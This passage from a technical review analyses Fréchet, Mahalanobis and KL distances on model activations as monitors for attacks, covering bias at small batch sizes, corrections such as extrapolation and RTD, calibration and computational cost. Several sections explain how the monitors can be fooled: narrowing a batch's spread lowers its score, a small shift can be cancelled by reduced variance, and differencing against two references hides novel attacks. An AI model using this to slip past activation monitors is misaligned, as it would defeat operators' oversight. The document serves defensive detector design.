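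An operator can check how much each direction contributed to a given Fréchet distance. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, take the optimal transport plan between the two Gaussians and average the squared distance it moves points along a chosen direction. Over any full set of perpendicular directions, these averages add up to the squared Fréchet distance, so each average is that direction's share of the total.

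Lee and Kim calculated how much each direction in the activations contributed to the squared distance between pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 and photographs from COCO, a standard collection. One direction out of 2,048 accounted for 24.0% of the squared distance, and the top three accounted for 30.3%. Along the first, the mean of the generated pictures was shifted towards simple scenes with a single subject. Along the second, the means coincided, but the generated pictures had 0.56 times the variance of the photographs. With activations from a different network, DINOv2, the top direction accounted for 14.0%. Lee and Kim did not study attacks, but a security analyst could use the same calculation to check whether an alarm comes from a harmless difference such as picture composition.

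### Distances that adjust for spread

The Mahalanobis distance of a point x from the reference set is

√((x − m₁)ᵀ S₁⁻¹ (x − m₁))

Here ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and S₁⁻¹ is the inverse of the reference covariance. For uncorrelated neurons, the formula divides each neuron's deviation by that neuron's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. Replacing x with the batch mean m₂ gives a distance between the two means. *Novelty Detection on Radio Astronomy Data using Signatures* (2024) points out that linear transformations of the data leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, so multiplying a neuron's activations by ten has no effect.

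The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence also takes the spread of the batch into account. For two Gaussians, the divergence of the batch from the reference is

½ [Tr(S₁⁻¹S₂) + (m₂ − m₁)ᵀ S₁⁻¹ (m₂ − m₁) − d + log(det S₁ / det S₂)]

The determinant, det, is the product of a matrix's eigenvalues. If the two covariances are equal, only the middle term remains, so the divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the means, as *Kernel Wasserstein Distance* (2019) notes.

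The table compares the three measures for changes in a single neuron.

| Change from reference to batch | Squared Fréchet distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance between means | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by 5, s.d. stays at 10 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Mean rises by 0.5, s.d. stays at 0.1 | 0.25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| S.d. rises from 10 to 10.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| S.d. rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.81 |

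*Quantifying How Much Has Been Learned from a Research Study* (2025) points out that the KL divergence depends on relative changes in standard deviation, while the Wasserstein-2 distance depends on absolute ones. In the last two rows, a doubling and a 1% increase get the same Fréchet score because both add 0.1 to the standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance's main weakness for batches is that it ignores their spread, which is why its column contains zeros. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to argue for a distance that includes both means and spreads.

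Adjusting for spread requires inverting a covariance matrix, which often causes problems. If a neuron outputs zero for every reference input, its variance is zero and S₁ has no inverse. If its variance is tiny, a trivial change in that neuron's output can outweigh all other differences. Gomes and colleagues found that the covariance matrices of intermediate layers were often close to having no inverse, and kept only the diagonal entries. The Fréchet formula contains no inverse, so it works in all these cases.

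The KL divergence is also infinite when the batch covariance is singular. A batch of 100 inputs has no variance in most directions of a 4,096-dimensional layer, so det S₂ is 0. People often add a small constant to the diagonal of each covariance matrix to avoid this, but the result then depends on the constant. *Aggregated Wasserstein Metric and State Registration for Hidden Markov Models* (2017) lists the ability to handle singular covariance matrices as an advantage of the Wasserstein distance.

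The Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians can be small even when they barely overlap. *Gaussian Word Embedding with a Wasserstein Distance Loss* (2018) gives the example of two Gaussians with variance ε³ and means ε apart. As ε shrinks, the Wasserstein-2 distance goes to 0, while the KL divergence, 1/(2ε), goes to infinity. The paper treats the first result as reasonable and the second as a defect. But at ε = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.001, so the means are ten standard deviations apart. A security monitor should probably treat that as a large difference, and the KL divergence of 50 reflects it better than the Wasserstein-2 distance of 0.01.

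A designer can divide each neuron's activation by its reference standard deviation before applying the Fréchet formula. This gives every neuron a comparable weight, and the formula still works for small batches. It also magnifies changes in neurons that hardly vary, along with any error in their estimated standard deviations, so neurons with almost no variance need a minimum divisor or have to be left out.

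### Single inputs

The squared Fréchet distance between a single input x and the reference activations is ‖x − m₁‖² + Tr(S₁). This formula is exact whatever the shape of the reference distribution, because the only possible transport plan moves every reference point to x. But it gives a poor anomaly score, because it ranks inputs only by their straight-line distance from the reference mean.

Neurons A and B from the earlier example have means of 0, no correlation, and standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, so the constant Tr(S₁) is 100.01. An input with activations (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean on neuron A and scores 200.01. An input with activations (0, 1) is ten standard deviations from the mean on neuron B but scores only 101.01. The average benign input scores 200.02, so by Fréchet distance the strange input looks much more normal than the average benign one. The Mahalanobis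 distances are 1 and 10, which rank the two inputs correctly.

Gomes and colleagues handle single inputs by giving each one the same spread as the reference distribution instead of zero. This works for their measure, the Fisher–Rao distance, because for two Gaussians with equal standard deviations it depends on the difference in means divided by that standard deviation. It would not help the Fréchet distance, because setting S₂ = S₁ removes the covariance term and leaves the squared straight-line distance ‖x − m₁‖², which is not scaled by the spread.

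The Mahalanobis distance also summarises the reference set by one mean and one covariance, so it is not a complete solution. If the reference activations form a hollow shell, a point at the centre has distance zero even though no reference activation is near it. *Signature Methods in Machine Learning* (2022) raises a similar objection to distances from the mean and instead uses the distance to the nearest reference point, adjusted for spread.

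### Batches with only a few attacks

The earlier calculation of how ordinary traffic dilutes an attack covered only the mean term, and the covariance term changes the result. Suppose that in one direction benign activations have a standard deviation of 1, and that each attack shifts the activation by D = 10. If a share p of the batch consists of attacks, the batch mean moves by pD. The batch variance in this direction becomes 1 + p(1 − p)D², because the batch now contains two groups a distance D apart. The squared Fréchet distance is therefore

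p²D² + (√(1 + p(1 − p)D²) − 1)²

| Share of attacks | Mean term | Covariance term | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| 40% | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At 10%, the total falls to about an eighteenth of its full value instead of a hundredth, because the covariance term offsets part of the drop.

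When D is above 2, the covariance term is larger than the mean term at small p, because variance depends on squared deviations. One attack in a batch of n inputs adds D/n to the mean but roughly D²/n to the variance. When p is very small, the variance rises by about pD² and the standard deviation by about half of that, so the covariance term is close to p²D⁴/4. This is D²/4 times the mean term, or 25 times for D = 10. For subtler attacks, with D of 2 or less, the mean term is larger for every p.

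The attacks add 0.18 to the squared distance, and whether that is noticeable depends on the rest of the layer. In a direction with a standard deviation of 100, a harmless 1% change in spread adds 1, more than five times as much as the attacks. A Mahalanobis check on each input avoids this problem, since each attack remains ten standard deviations from the mean however many benign inputs are in the batch. Comparing whole batches is more useful when every input shifts slightly, perhaps by half a standard deviation. No single input looks unusual then, but the batch mean shifts by the same half a standard deviation.

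### Comparing a batch with two references

An operator who has examples of attacks can compute the squared distance to a benign reference and subtract the squared distance to a malicious one. A positive result means that the batch is closer to the malicious reference. Let m and S be the mean and covariance of the batch, let B and M mark the benign and malicious references, and write R(S, S_B) for Tr((S_B^(1/2) S S_B^(1/2))^(1/2)). The difference is

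‖m − m_B‖² − ‖m − m_M‖² + Tr(S_B) − Tr(S_M) − 2R(S, S_B) + 2R(S, S_M)

The batch's total variance, Tr(S), appears in both distances and has already cancelled. Expanding the first two terms also cancels ‖m‖², which leaves

2(m_M − m_B)·(m − (m_B + m_M)/2) + Tr(S_B) − Tr(S_M) − 2R(S, S_B) + 2R(S, S_M)

The first part depends only on where the batch mean falls along the line from the benign mean to the malicious mean. It is positive if the batch mean is closer to the malicious mean than to the benign mean. The remaining terms compare the batch's covariance with those of the two references.

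*KD2M* (2025) points out that when all the covariance matrices are diagonal, the Fréchet distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between lists of means and standard deviations. Each distribution is then a point with 2d coordinates, and the rule picks the nearer of the two reference points. For example, suppose a single neuron has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on benign inputs, and mean 4 and standard deviation 3 on attacks. A batch with mean 1 and standard deviation 2.5 has a squared distance of 3.25 to the benign point and 9.25 to the attack point. The difference is −6, so the batch counts as benign. The batch's mean contributes −8 to this difference and its standard deviation contributes 2.

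If the two references have equal covariances, all the covariance terms cancel, whatever the covariance of the batch, and the detector is a linear classifier applied to the batch mean. For a single input, the detector is linear even if the reference covariances differ, because S is zero and only the constant Tr(S_B) − Tr(S_M) remains. Subtracting squared Mahalanobis distances with a shared covariance matrix also gives a linear rule, but its weight vector is the inverse covariance times m_M − m_B instead of m_M − m_B, so directions with high variance get less weight.

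Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels changes that are irrelevant to the choice between the references. If both references have a mean of 0 on some other neuron and a new topic raises the batch's mean there to 50, each squared distance grows by 2,500 and their difference stays the same. Gomes and colleagues describe a related method by Ren and colleagues, who subtract the Mahalanobis distance to a general background distribution so that features common to normal and abnormal inputs count for less.

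But the same cancellation hides new kinds of attack. If a batch's mean is shifted by 50 from both references in an unfamiliar direction, the difference between its two squared distances is the same as it would be without the shift. The difference can also miss batches that contain only a few malicious inputs. In the earlier example with D = 10, suppose the malicious reference has mean 10 and the same standard deviation as the benign one. The difference is then 200p − 100, so a threshold of 0 flags a batch only if more than half of it is malicious. At p = 1%, the covariance term supplied 94% of the squared distance from the benign reference, and the subtraction removes that term entirely. An operator with both references should therefore use benign batches to calibrate the threshold for the difference, instead of setting it to 0, and keep a separate alarm for the distance to the benign reference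 alone.

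## How many inputs a reliable estimate needs

A detector must estimate the mean and covariance of the batch's distribution from only n inputs. The resulting plug-in estimate of the Fréchet distance is too high on average, even if the batch comes from the same distribution as the reference set. In a wide layer, this excess can be hundreds of times larger than the change an attack causes.

### Why the estimate is too high

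If a single neuron's benign activations follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the operator knows both values exactly, the sample mean of a benign batch of n = 100 inputs will still typically differ from 0 by about 0.1. The square of that error averages 1/n, or 0.01. The sample standard deviation typically differs from 1 by about 0.07, and the square of that error averages about 1/(2n), or 0.005. The squared Fréchet distance adds the two squares, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Its expected estimate is therefore about 0.015, although the true value is 0.

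A layer with d such neurons, all uncorrelated, has d means to estimate, and each adds 1/n. Its covariance matrix has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, and each adds about 1/(2n), including the covariances whose true value is 0. If n is much larger than d, the expected squared distance for an unchanged distribution is therefore about

d/n + d(d + 1)/(4n)

The same result follows from the expansion that Chen and colleagues use to analyse the estimate. For Gaussian activations with an identity covariance matrix, a layer width of d = 768 and n = 10,000 inputs, the calculated distance is 14.8, even though the true distance is zero. The covariance term accounts for more than 99% of this excess. The excess halves when the number of inputs doubles and roughly quadruples when the layer width doubles.

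The calculation assumes that the reference statistics are known exactly. If they also come from a sample of 10,000, their errors increase the expected distance by about the same amount again, so the expected distance between the two samples is close to 30.

Real layers usually have a smaller excess than this because their variance is uneven, so d and n alone don't determine the excess. For an unchanged distribution, Chen and colleagues' expansion implies that each pair of principal directions of the covariance, with variances a and b, adds ab/((a + b)n). This is never more than the smaller variance divided by n, so directions with almost no variance add almost nothing. Suppose the 768-dimensional layer keeps its total variance of 768, but ten directions hold 700 of it and the other 758 share the rest equally. The expected excess at n = 10,000 then falls from 14.8 to 1.6.

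The 1/n dependence shows up in real data. When Chen compared two samples of real image features in *What FID Hides*, making the samples 12.5 times larger made the squared distance about 12 times smaller.

### Batches smaller than the layer

A security monitor rarely has 10,000 inputs from one user. Suppose it has 100 inputs and the layer has 4,096 neurons. The sample then varies in at most 99 directions and has no variance in the other 3,997. The formula gives the same result as it would if the underlying distribution really had no variance in those 3,997 directions. The total sample variance is still about 4,096, which is correct, so the 99 directions have a variance of about 41 each instead of 1.

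With an identity reference covariance, Tr(S₁) and Tr(S₂) are both about d. The matrix square root in the formula has about n nonzero eigenvalues, each about √(d/n), and their sum is √(nd). The covariance term is therefore roughly

2d − 2√(nd)

This gives an expected excess of about 6,900 for n = 100 and about 5,600 for n = 400, again calculated for an unchanged distribution. Quadrupling the batch removes less than a fifth of the excess here, whereas it would remove three quarters if n were much larger than d. The monitor would need about 4.2 million inputs to reduce the expected excess in this layer to 1.

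### Extrapolation to an infinite sample

*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019), a paper on image generators, explains why the excess shrinks as 1/n and proposes a way to remove it. A sample average is the true average plus a random error. If a score is a smooth, curved function of the sample average, the expected score is approximately the true score plus half the function's second derivative times the average squared error. The average squared error is proportional to 1/n, so the bias is K/n plus smaller terms. K depends on how variable the data are, so it differs between distributions.

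Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/n for several well-known image generators and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. They also trained two generators with identical architectures and found that which one had the better FID depended on the sample size. They concluded that using the same number of images for every generator does not make the scores comparable. A detector has the same problem if one batch scores higher than another of equal size only because its activations are more variable.

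If the points lie on a line, extending the line to 1/n = 0 gives the score for an infinite sample. Chong and Forsyth generated 50,000 images, computed FID on 15 random subsets of between 5,000 and 50,000 images, fit a line and read off its intercept. The line's predictions of FID at 100,000 images were close to the directly computed values. They reduced the noise further by feeding the generator evenly spread starting points instead of random ones. A monitor cannot space its inputs evenly, because users choose them.

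Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler version of the method. It splits the inputs into one third and two thirds, computes the distance for each part, then doubles the larger part's distance and subtracts the smaller part's. In the 768-dimensional example with 30,000 inputs, the parts contain 10,000 and 20,000 inputs and have expected distances of 14.8 and 7.4. Since 2 × 7.4 − 14.8 = 0, the excess cancels, whatever the value of K. The part of the bias that shrinks as 1/n² or faster does not cancel.

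### How fast the error can shrink

Chong and Forsyth supported extrapolation with experiments but did not prove how many samples it needs. Chen and colleagues prove how many samples are needed for a precisely defined problem. The reference distribution is a Gaussian with a known mean and covariance, and the batch consists of n independent draws from a Gaussian with an unknown mean and covariance. Both distributions have a variance of at most 1 in every direction, and their means are at most 1 apart. Some such limit is necessary because the squared distance depends on the scale of the activations. The task is to estimate the squared distance to within a chosen error ε with probability at least 2/3.

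The table lists their results. The last column shows how the number of inputs needed for a fixed error grows with d, and gives the value for d = 4,096. Both columns omit constant factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for choosing a batch size.

| Estimator | Worst-case error | Inputs needed at a fixed error |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | √(d/n) + d²/n | d², or 16.8 million |
| First-order extrapolation | √(d/n) + d³/n² | d^(3/2), or 262,144 |
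| Second-order extrapolation | √(d/n) + d⁴/n³ | d^(4/3), or 65,536 |
| Relative Taylor debiasing | √(d/n) | d, or 4,096 |

The √(d/n) term in all four rows comes from random variation between batches, and the rest is bias. In wide layers, bias is by far the larger part of the plug-in estimate's error, so averaging the results of many batches would not help. First-order extrapolation multiplies the bias by d/n, which reduces it only if n is larger than d.

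Second-order extrapolation also cancels the part of the bias that shrinks as 1/n². Estimates from small subsets are noisier, so Chen and colleagues give them less weight when fitting the curve. They call this method variance-aware linear extrapolation, or VALE.

Relative Taylor debiasing (RTD) attacks the cause of the bias, which is that the formula multiplies sampling errors by themselves. Suppose someone wants the square of an unknown mean, and the true mean is 0. Squaring the average of n inputs with variance 1 gives 1/n on average, which is too high. Averaging each half of the inputs separately and multiplying the two averages gives 0 on average, because the errors in the two halves are independent. RTD applies this idea to the covariance term:

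1. Set aside some of the inputs and compute a rough covariance matrix from them.
2. Compute the covariance term between the reference and this rough matrix.
3. Express the effect of the rough matrix's error as a series of corrections: a linear one, a quadratic one, a cubic one and so on.
4. Estimate the corrections from the remaining inputs. The quadratic correction uses two separate groups of inputs, the cubic one uses three, and so on, so no group's error is multiplied by itself.
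5. Stop after a number of corrections that grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, and add the ordinary mean term.

Chen and colleagues say they found this strategy in conversations with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol Pro. They also prove that no other method can reduce the number of inputs by more than a constant factor. Any method that works for every pair of distributions in their problem needs at least d/(128ε²) inputs, which is 3,200 for d = 4,096 and an error of ε = 0.1.

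### Tests on synthetic and real data

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on Gaussians with 5,000 dimensions and a true squared distance of 5. Each of the 50 trials used 100,000 inputs.

| Estimator | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across trials |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 37.86 | 0.014 |
| First-order extrapolation | −9.13 | 0.032 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.92 | 0.029 |
| Third-order extrapolation | 4.75 | 0.045 |
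| RTD | 4.90 | 0.116 |

The plug-in estimate is more than seven times the true value but hardly varies between trials, so agreement between trials is no evidence that it is accurate. The error agrees with the formula for an unchanged distribution. The variances here are close to one half instead of 1, so the predicted excess is about 0.52 × d(d + 1)/(4n), or 32.7, and the observed excess was 32.9.

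First-order extrapolation overcorrected so much that its estimate of a squared distance was negative. The fits included subsets as small as 5,000 inputs, or one input per dimension. At that size, the part of the bias that a straight line cannot fit is large.

The tests on real networks used seven image generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. No one knows the true distances for these generators, so Chen and colleagues compared each estimate with one computed from 300,000 images. The table shows the average error with 2,048-dimensional Inception features.

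| Images | Plug-in | First-order extrapolation | Second-order VALE | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

These errors are measured against values that RTD itself produced from 300,000 images, which could favour it. But when Chen and colleagues used plug-in or extrapolated values instead, RTD still had the smallest error on Inception features at 50,000 images. With DINOv2 features, second-order VALE had an error of 1.26, slightly lower than RTD's, while the plug-in estimate had an error of 6.94.

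With 10,000 images, the method with the best theoretical guarantee was almost thirty times worse than no correction. The guarantee applies only if the number of images is at least some constant multiple of the number of dimensions, and five images per dimension were evidently too few. Chen and colleagues recommend RTD at 50,000 images and second-order VALE at 10,000, but neither recommendation covers a monitor with a few hundred inputs.

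### Corrections when inputs are scarce

The closest evidence for small batches comes from medical imaging. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) compared real and generated chest X-rays within groups of patients of the same age range, sex and race. Some groups had fewer than 100 images, while the features had 2,048 dimensions. With the same generator and pool of images, reducing the sample from 600 images to 150 raised the squared Fréchet distance by 12%, and reducing it to 60 raised the squared distance by 25%. A version of maximum mean discrepancy with an unbiased estimator changed by only about half a percent.

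Ibrahim and colleagues then tried to extrapolate from 150 images, using groups large enough to give a better value for comparison. They fitted the distance against 1/n and extended the line, which recovered only 36% of the gap between the distance at 150 images and the distance for the full group. The relation was not linear at such small sizes, and its slope near the actual sample sizes was about three times that of a line fitted over a wide range. These results agree with the theory, in which extrapolation has no advantage until n exceeds d. They therefore used the extrapolated values only to check their conclusions.

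Random-matrix theory provides another correction when d and n are both large. It describes how sampling spreads out the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix. For example, if all the true eigenvalues are 1, with d = 768 and n = 10,000, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.52 to 1.63. The correction works backwards from this pattern to estimate the true distance. Chen and colleagues cite two 2019 papers by Tiomoko and Couillet that do this for the Wasserstein distance, but note that the guarantees hold only in the limit of infinitely large d and n.

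Covariance shrinkage replaces the batch covariance S₂ with a weighted average, (1 − α)S₂ + αT, where T is a simple target matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. A common target is the identity matrix multiplied by the average variance. Shrinkage adds variance in directions where a small batch has none, but it also pulls the estimate towards the target. If the true covariance were the identity, shrinkage would appear to solve the problem completely, because the target would be correct. In a real layer, where a few directions account for most of the variance, that target could be far from the covariance of any benign batch.

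Using the reference covariance S₁ as the target avoids this problem, but it shrinks differences caused by an attack as much as those caused by sampling error. Setting α = 0.5 halves every difference between S₂ and S₁, which reduces the covariance term to about a quarter of its value when the differences are small. This mainly gives the mean term more weight relative to the covariance term. If software chooses α separately for each batch, two batches with the same true distance can receive different amounts of shrinkage.

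Reducing the dimension d is a simpler option. If the operator keeps only the 50 directions with the highest reference variance and rescales each to a variance of 1, the expected excess for a batch of 400 falls from about 5,600 to 1.7. The detector then misses any change outside those 50 directions, which is a serious loss if the signs of an attack lie in low-variance directions.

### Thresholds from batches of the same size

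A detector does not need the true distance. If every benign batch of 100 inputs scores about 6,950 (about 6,900 from the covariance term and about 40 from the mean term), the operator can set the threshold slightly above that. On this view, the threshold already accounts for the excess, which is constant, so a monitor does not need corrections such as RTD.

The score for an unchanged distribution is nearly constant, as the argument claims. For a Gaussian distribution, its standard deviation is about 0.04 in the example with 768 dimensions and 10,000 inputs, and about 8 in the example with 4,096 dimensions and 100 inputs. Suppose an attack shifts 100 of the 4,096 neurons by half a standard deviation each. This adds 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the squared distance, which is small compared with the unchanged distribution's score of 6,950 but more than three times the score's standard deviation of 8.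 A small batch can therefore be enough. Mei and colleagues' detector for model stealing, described earlier, worked well with windows of 16 or 32 queries.

The random variation remains, and nearly all of it comes from the covariance term. In the same example, the mean term averages 41 for benign batches with a standard deviation of 0.9, so a shift of 25 is more than 25 standard deviations. An operator with small batches should therefore calibrate the two terms separately, because adding them can hide a clear change in the mean behind noise from a covariance that 100 inputs are too few to determine.

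A bigger problem is that the excess varies with the batch's own covariance. The table shows this for n = 100, d = 4,096 and an identity reference covariance. The values are calculated from the approximation 2d − 2√(nd), extended to batches with a different spread, with the mean term included.

| Batch | True squared distance | Expected plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 6,950 |
| 100 neurons shifted by half a standard deviation | 25 | 6,980 |
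| All standard deviations 10% higher | 41 | 7,690 |
| All standard deviations 1% lower | 0.4 | 6,880 |
| All standard deviations 50% lower | 1,024 | 4,490 |

The last batch is the most abnormal of the five, but it has by far the lowest score. With so few inputs, narrowing a batch lowers its score through Tr(S₂) more than the larger true difference raises it. An attacker who sends near-copies of one input, as in many privacy attacks, may produce such a batch. Any detector that raises an alarm only for high distances, including the patented one, could rate it as safer than ordinary traffic. If an attack shifts 100 neurons as in the second row but also lowers every standard deviation by only 0.4%, the two effects on the score roughly cancel.

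Flagging unusually low distances as well as high ones would catch the narrow batch, and so would checking Tr(S₂) separately. More inputs also help. With 10,000 inputs and 768 dimensions, the reversal affects only batches whose standard deviations are less than about 2% below normal.

How much the excess varies depends on how similar the distributions are. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the slope of the distance against 1/n differed by only about 9% between patient groups, and correcting for sample size did not change the order of the generators within any of the 42 groups. Chong and Forsyth found very different slopes for generators that produced different kinds of images. Chest X-rays resemble each other more than an attacker's prompts resemble ordinary ones, so the slopes would probably vary more for a detector than they did in the medical study.

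The excess in the class-conditioned distance is larger for classes with few queries, so calibration has to allow for this too. The operator needs either distances measured on benign queries for each class at several group sizes, or a rule that ignores classes with too few queries.

### Where the calibration batches come from

An operator needs several hundred benign batches to estimate the 99th percentile of benign distances with any confidence. At 400 inputs each, 500 batches would take 200,000 inputs. Resampling lets the operator use a smaller pool of benign inputs. The operator draws 400 inputs from the pool at random, computes their distance from the reference, returns them to the pool and repeats this thousands of times. DriftLens also sets its thresholds with random benign windows. Because the draws overlap, 10,000 draws from a pool of 5,000 inputs provide less information than 10,000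 separate batches.

No input should appear twice within one draw, because repeated inputs reduce the number of distinct activations and so change the excess that the threshold is supposed to match. Chen and colleagues noticed that Chong and Forsyth describe drawing with replacement in their text, but their algorithm and code shuffle the pool and take inputs from the front, which is the right method to copy.

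Random draws can also make benign batches look more alike than they are. Each draw from the pool mixes inputs from many users and days, but the detector may score a batch from a single user asking about one topic. Real batches then vary far more than the draws, and a threshold set from the draws will cause too many false alarms. Calibration is safer with batches built the same way as the detector's, using one user's consecutive inputs if that is what it monitors.

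The same problem arises if a text detector treats every token as a separate data point. Ten thousand tokens from 20 prompts contain much less information about the covariance than 10,000 tokens from 10,000 prompts, because tokens in the same prompt have correlated activations. The formulas for the excess assume independent inputs, so using the number of tokens as n makes the estimate look more reliable than it is.

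### Permutation tests

A permutation test derives its threshold from the batch being tested. The operator pools the n new inputs with n benign reference inputs, shuffles them, splits them into two groups of n and computes the distance between the groups. The operator does this 999 times and counts how many of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the distance between the new and reference inputs. If the count is c, the p-value is (c + 1)/1,000. When the new and reference inputs come from the same distribution, an alarm set at p ≤ 0.01 will go off at most 1% of the time.

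This guarantee does not require Gaussian activations, a large n or knowledge of the bias, because if the two distributions are the same, the original division is one more random division, and all of them have the same excess on average. A permutation test also handles the batch with halved standard deviations. The two groups' variances have nearly the same sum however the operator divides the inputs, so the batch's low variance no longer puts its score below the others.

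For a permutation test, the operator has to keep the individual reference activations, since a stored mean and covariance cannot be shuffled. The inputs must also be interchangeable, so the operator should move tokens from the same prompt between groups together. Otherwise, their similarity will cause false alarms. A low p-value, like a large distance, does not show that the batch is malicious.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that needs less computation to detect changes in a deployed model's data. It splits the training data, reference data from the same distribution, and new data into equal numbers of chunks, then matches chunks across the three sets. For each match, it subtracts the training-to-new distance from the training-to-reference distance. A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is zero.

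As Tan and colleagues point out, some distances are always positive, even between samples from the same distribution. Both distances in a match contain this excess, so subtracting one from the other cancels it on average if nothing has changed. The t-test is two-tailed, so an unusually small distance to the new data also counts as a change.

Tan and colleagues recommend that the number of inputs per chunk be one to two times the number of chunks, which is roughly 70 to 100 inputs per chunk for their 5,000 simulated inputs with 100 dimensions. They tested the Wasserstein-1 distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the KL divergence, but not the Fréchet distance. Small chunks would be a particular problem for the Fréchet distance in a wide layer, because each chunk would have far fewer inputs than dimensions. But chunking takes less computation, since 50 chunks require only 100 distance calculations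 on small samples, while a permutation test with 999 shuffles requires 1,000 on the full batch.

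## What the calculation costs in large layers

Even a basic detector calculates the distance for every batch, and a permutation test multiplies that computation by 1,000. In a wide layer, nearly all the computation is for the covariance term. If the batches are small, a detector can avoid most of it and still get the same distance.

### Operations and memory

If a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation, the mean of n activations in a layer of d neurons takes about nd operations. The covariance takes about nd², because each input contributes a product for every pair of neurons. The matrix square root takes some multiple of d³. For n = 100 and d = 4,096, the mean takes about 0.4 million operations, the covariance about 1.7 billion and the square root at least 69 billion. A layer four times as wide needs 64 times as many operations for the square root.

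The covariance matrix for a layer of width d has d² entries. Stored as 32-bit numbers, at four bytes each, they take 67 MB for d = 4,096 and 1.07 GB for d = 16,384. Reference covariances for 32 layers of width 4,096 take 2.1 GB. Each matrix is symmetric, so storing each pair of equal entries once roughly halves the memory.

Collecting the covariance takes little compute compared with running the model. In a common design for language models, a layer of width d has about 12d² weights and uses each once per token. Adding every token's activation to a running covariance therefore takes about a twelfth as much compute as the layer itself, and far less if the detector takes one activation per prompt. The matrix square root takes the same amount of compute regardless of batch size, so it is inefficient for small batches.

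Correcting the estimate for sampling bias adds little running time in theory. Chen and colleagues show that extrapolation's running time grows with n and d at the same rate as the plug-in estimate's, and that RTD's grows only slightly faster.

### A smaller matrix with the same eigenvalues

The distance formula uses only the trace of the matrix square root, so a program can skip computing the square root itself. *The Wasserstein transform* (2018) points out that the program doesn't need to compute S₁^(1/2) either. The trace is the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues of S₁S₂. If the eigenvalues are 9, 4 and 0, the trace is 3 + 2 + 0 = 5. Finding all d eigenvalues still takes on the order of d³ operations.

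*The Gaussian Transform* (2020) saves time by using only the largest eigenvalues. The formula subtracts twice the sum of the square roots of these eigenvalues, so omitting some can only raise the distance. The error is small if a few directions hold nearly all the variance. But if the means are equal and both covariances are the 4,096-dimensional identity matrix, using only the 100 largest eigenvalues gives a squared distance of 7,992 instead of 0.

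When n is smaller than d, an exact shortcut exists. Mathiasen and Hvilshøj (2020), in *Backpropagating through Fréchet Inception Distance*, introduced it for FID. Subtract the batch mean from each activation, divide by √(n − 1), and place the results side by side as the columns of a matrix C with d rows and n columns. The batch covariance is then S₂ = CCᵀ, so S₁S₂ = S₁CCᵀ. Moving a factor from one end of such a product to the other leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so they are also the nonzero eigenvalues of

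CᵀS₁C

which has only n rows and n columns. Multiplying S₁ by C takes nd² operations, multiplying Cᵀ by the result takes n²d, and finding the eigenvalues takes a multiple of n³. For n = 100 and d = 4,096, the total is about 1.7 billion, compared with at least 69 billion for the square root. The program never has to build S₂, because Tr(S₂) is the sum of the squared entries of C.

For example, suppose a layer has three neurons with reference covariance diag(4, 1, 1), and the batch contains two inputs with activations (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). The batch mean is (1, 0, 0), so the columns of C are (−1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0). CᵀS₁C has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 4), with eigenvalues 8 and 0. The trace of its square root is √8, or about 2.83, so the covariance term is 6 + 2 − 2 × 2.83 ≈ 2.34. Taking the square root of the full 3 × 3 product S₁S₂ gives the same answer, since S₂ = diag(2, 0, 0) and S₁S₂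 = diag(8, 0, 0).

Mathiasen and Hvilshøj wanted to train image generators to lower their FID directly, which requires computing the distance at every training step. With 128 images per step and 2,048-dimensional features, their method cut the time from 12.15 seconds to 0.23 seconds (about 53 times faster). It was at least 25 times faster at every batch size they tried, from 8 to 256. Most of the remaining time went into running the Inception network on the images, which a monitor doesn't need to do.

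The shortcut gives the plug-in estimate, so it does nothing about the excess that small batches cause.

### Numerical failures and repairs

In exact arithmetic, S₁S₂ has no negative eigenvalues. Rounding errors can turn a zero eigenvalue into a small negative or complex number, whose square root has an imaginary part. Lee and Kim explain that general square-root routines such as SciPy's *sqrtm* can therefore return complex results for a singular product. They give the example of Protein FID, a score for generated protein structures that uses 32-dimensional features. Its reference implementation rejects results whose imaginary part is too large. It works on a sample of 40 structures but fails on a sample of 32, which can vary in at most 31 directions around their mean.

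A calculation that finishes without an error message can still be badly wrong, because square roots magnify small errors near zero. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so if the largest eigenvalue is 10,000, eigenvalues that should be zero will typically be off by about 0.001, and the square root of 0.001 is about 0.03. A batch of 100 inputs in a 4,096-dimensional layer leaves 3,997 zero eigenvalues. If half of them come out as 0.001, they add about 63 to the trace and lower the squared distance by twice that, about 126.

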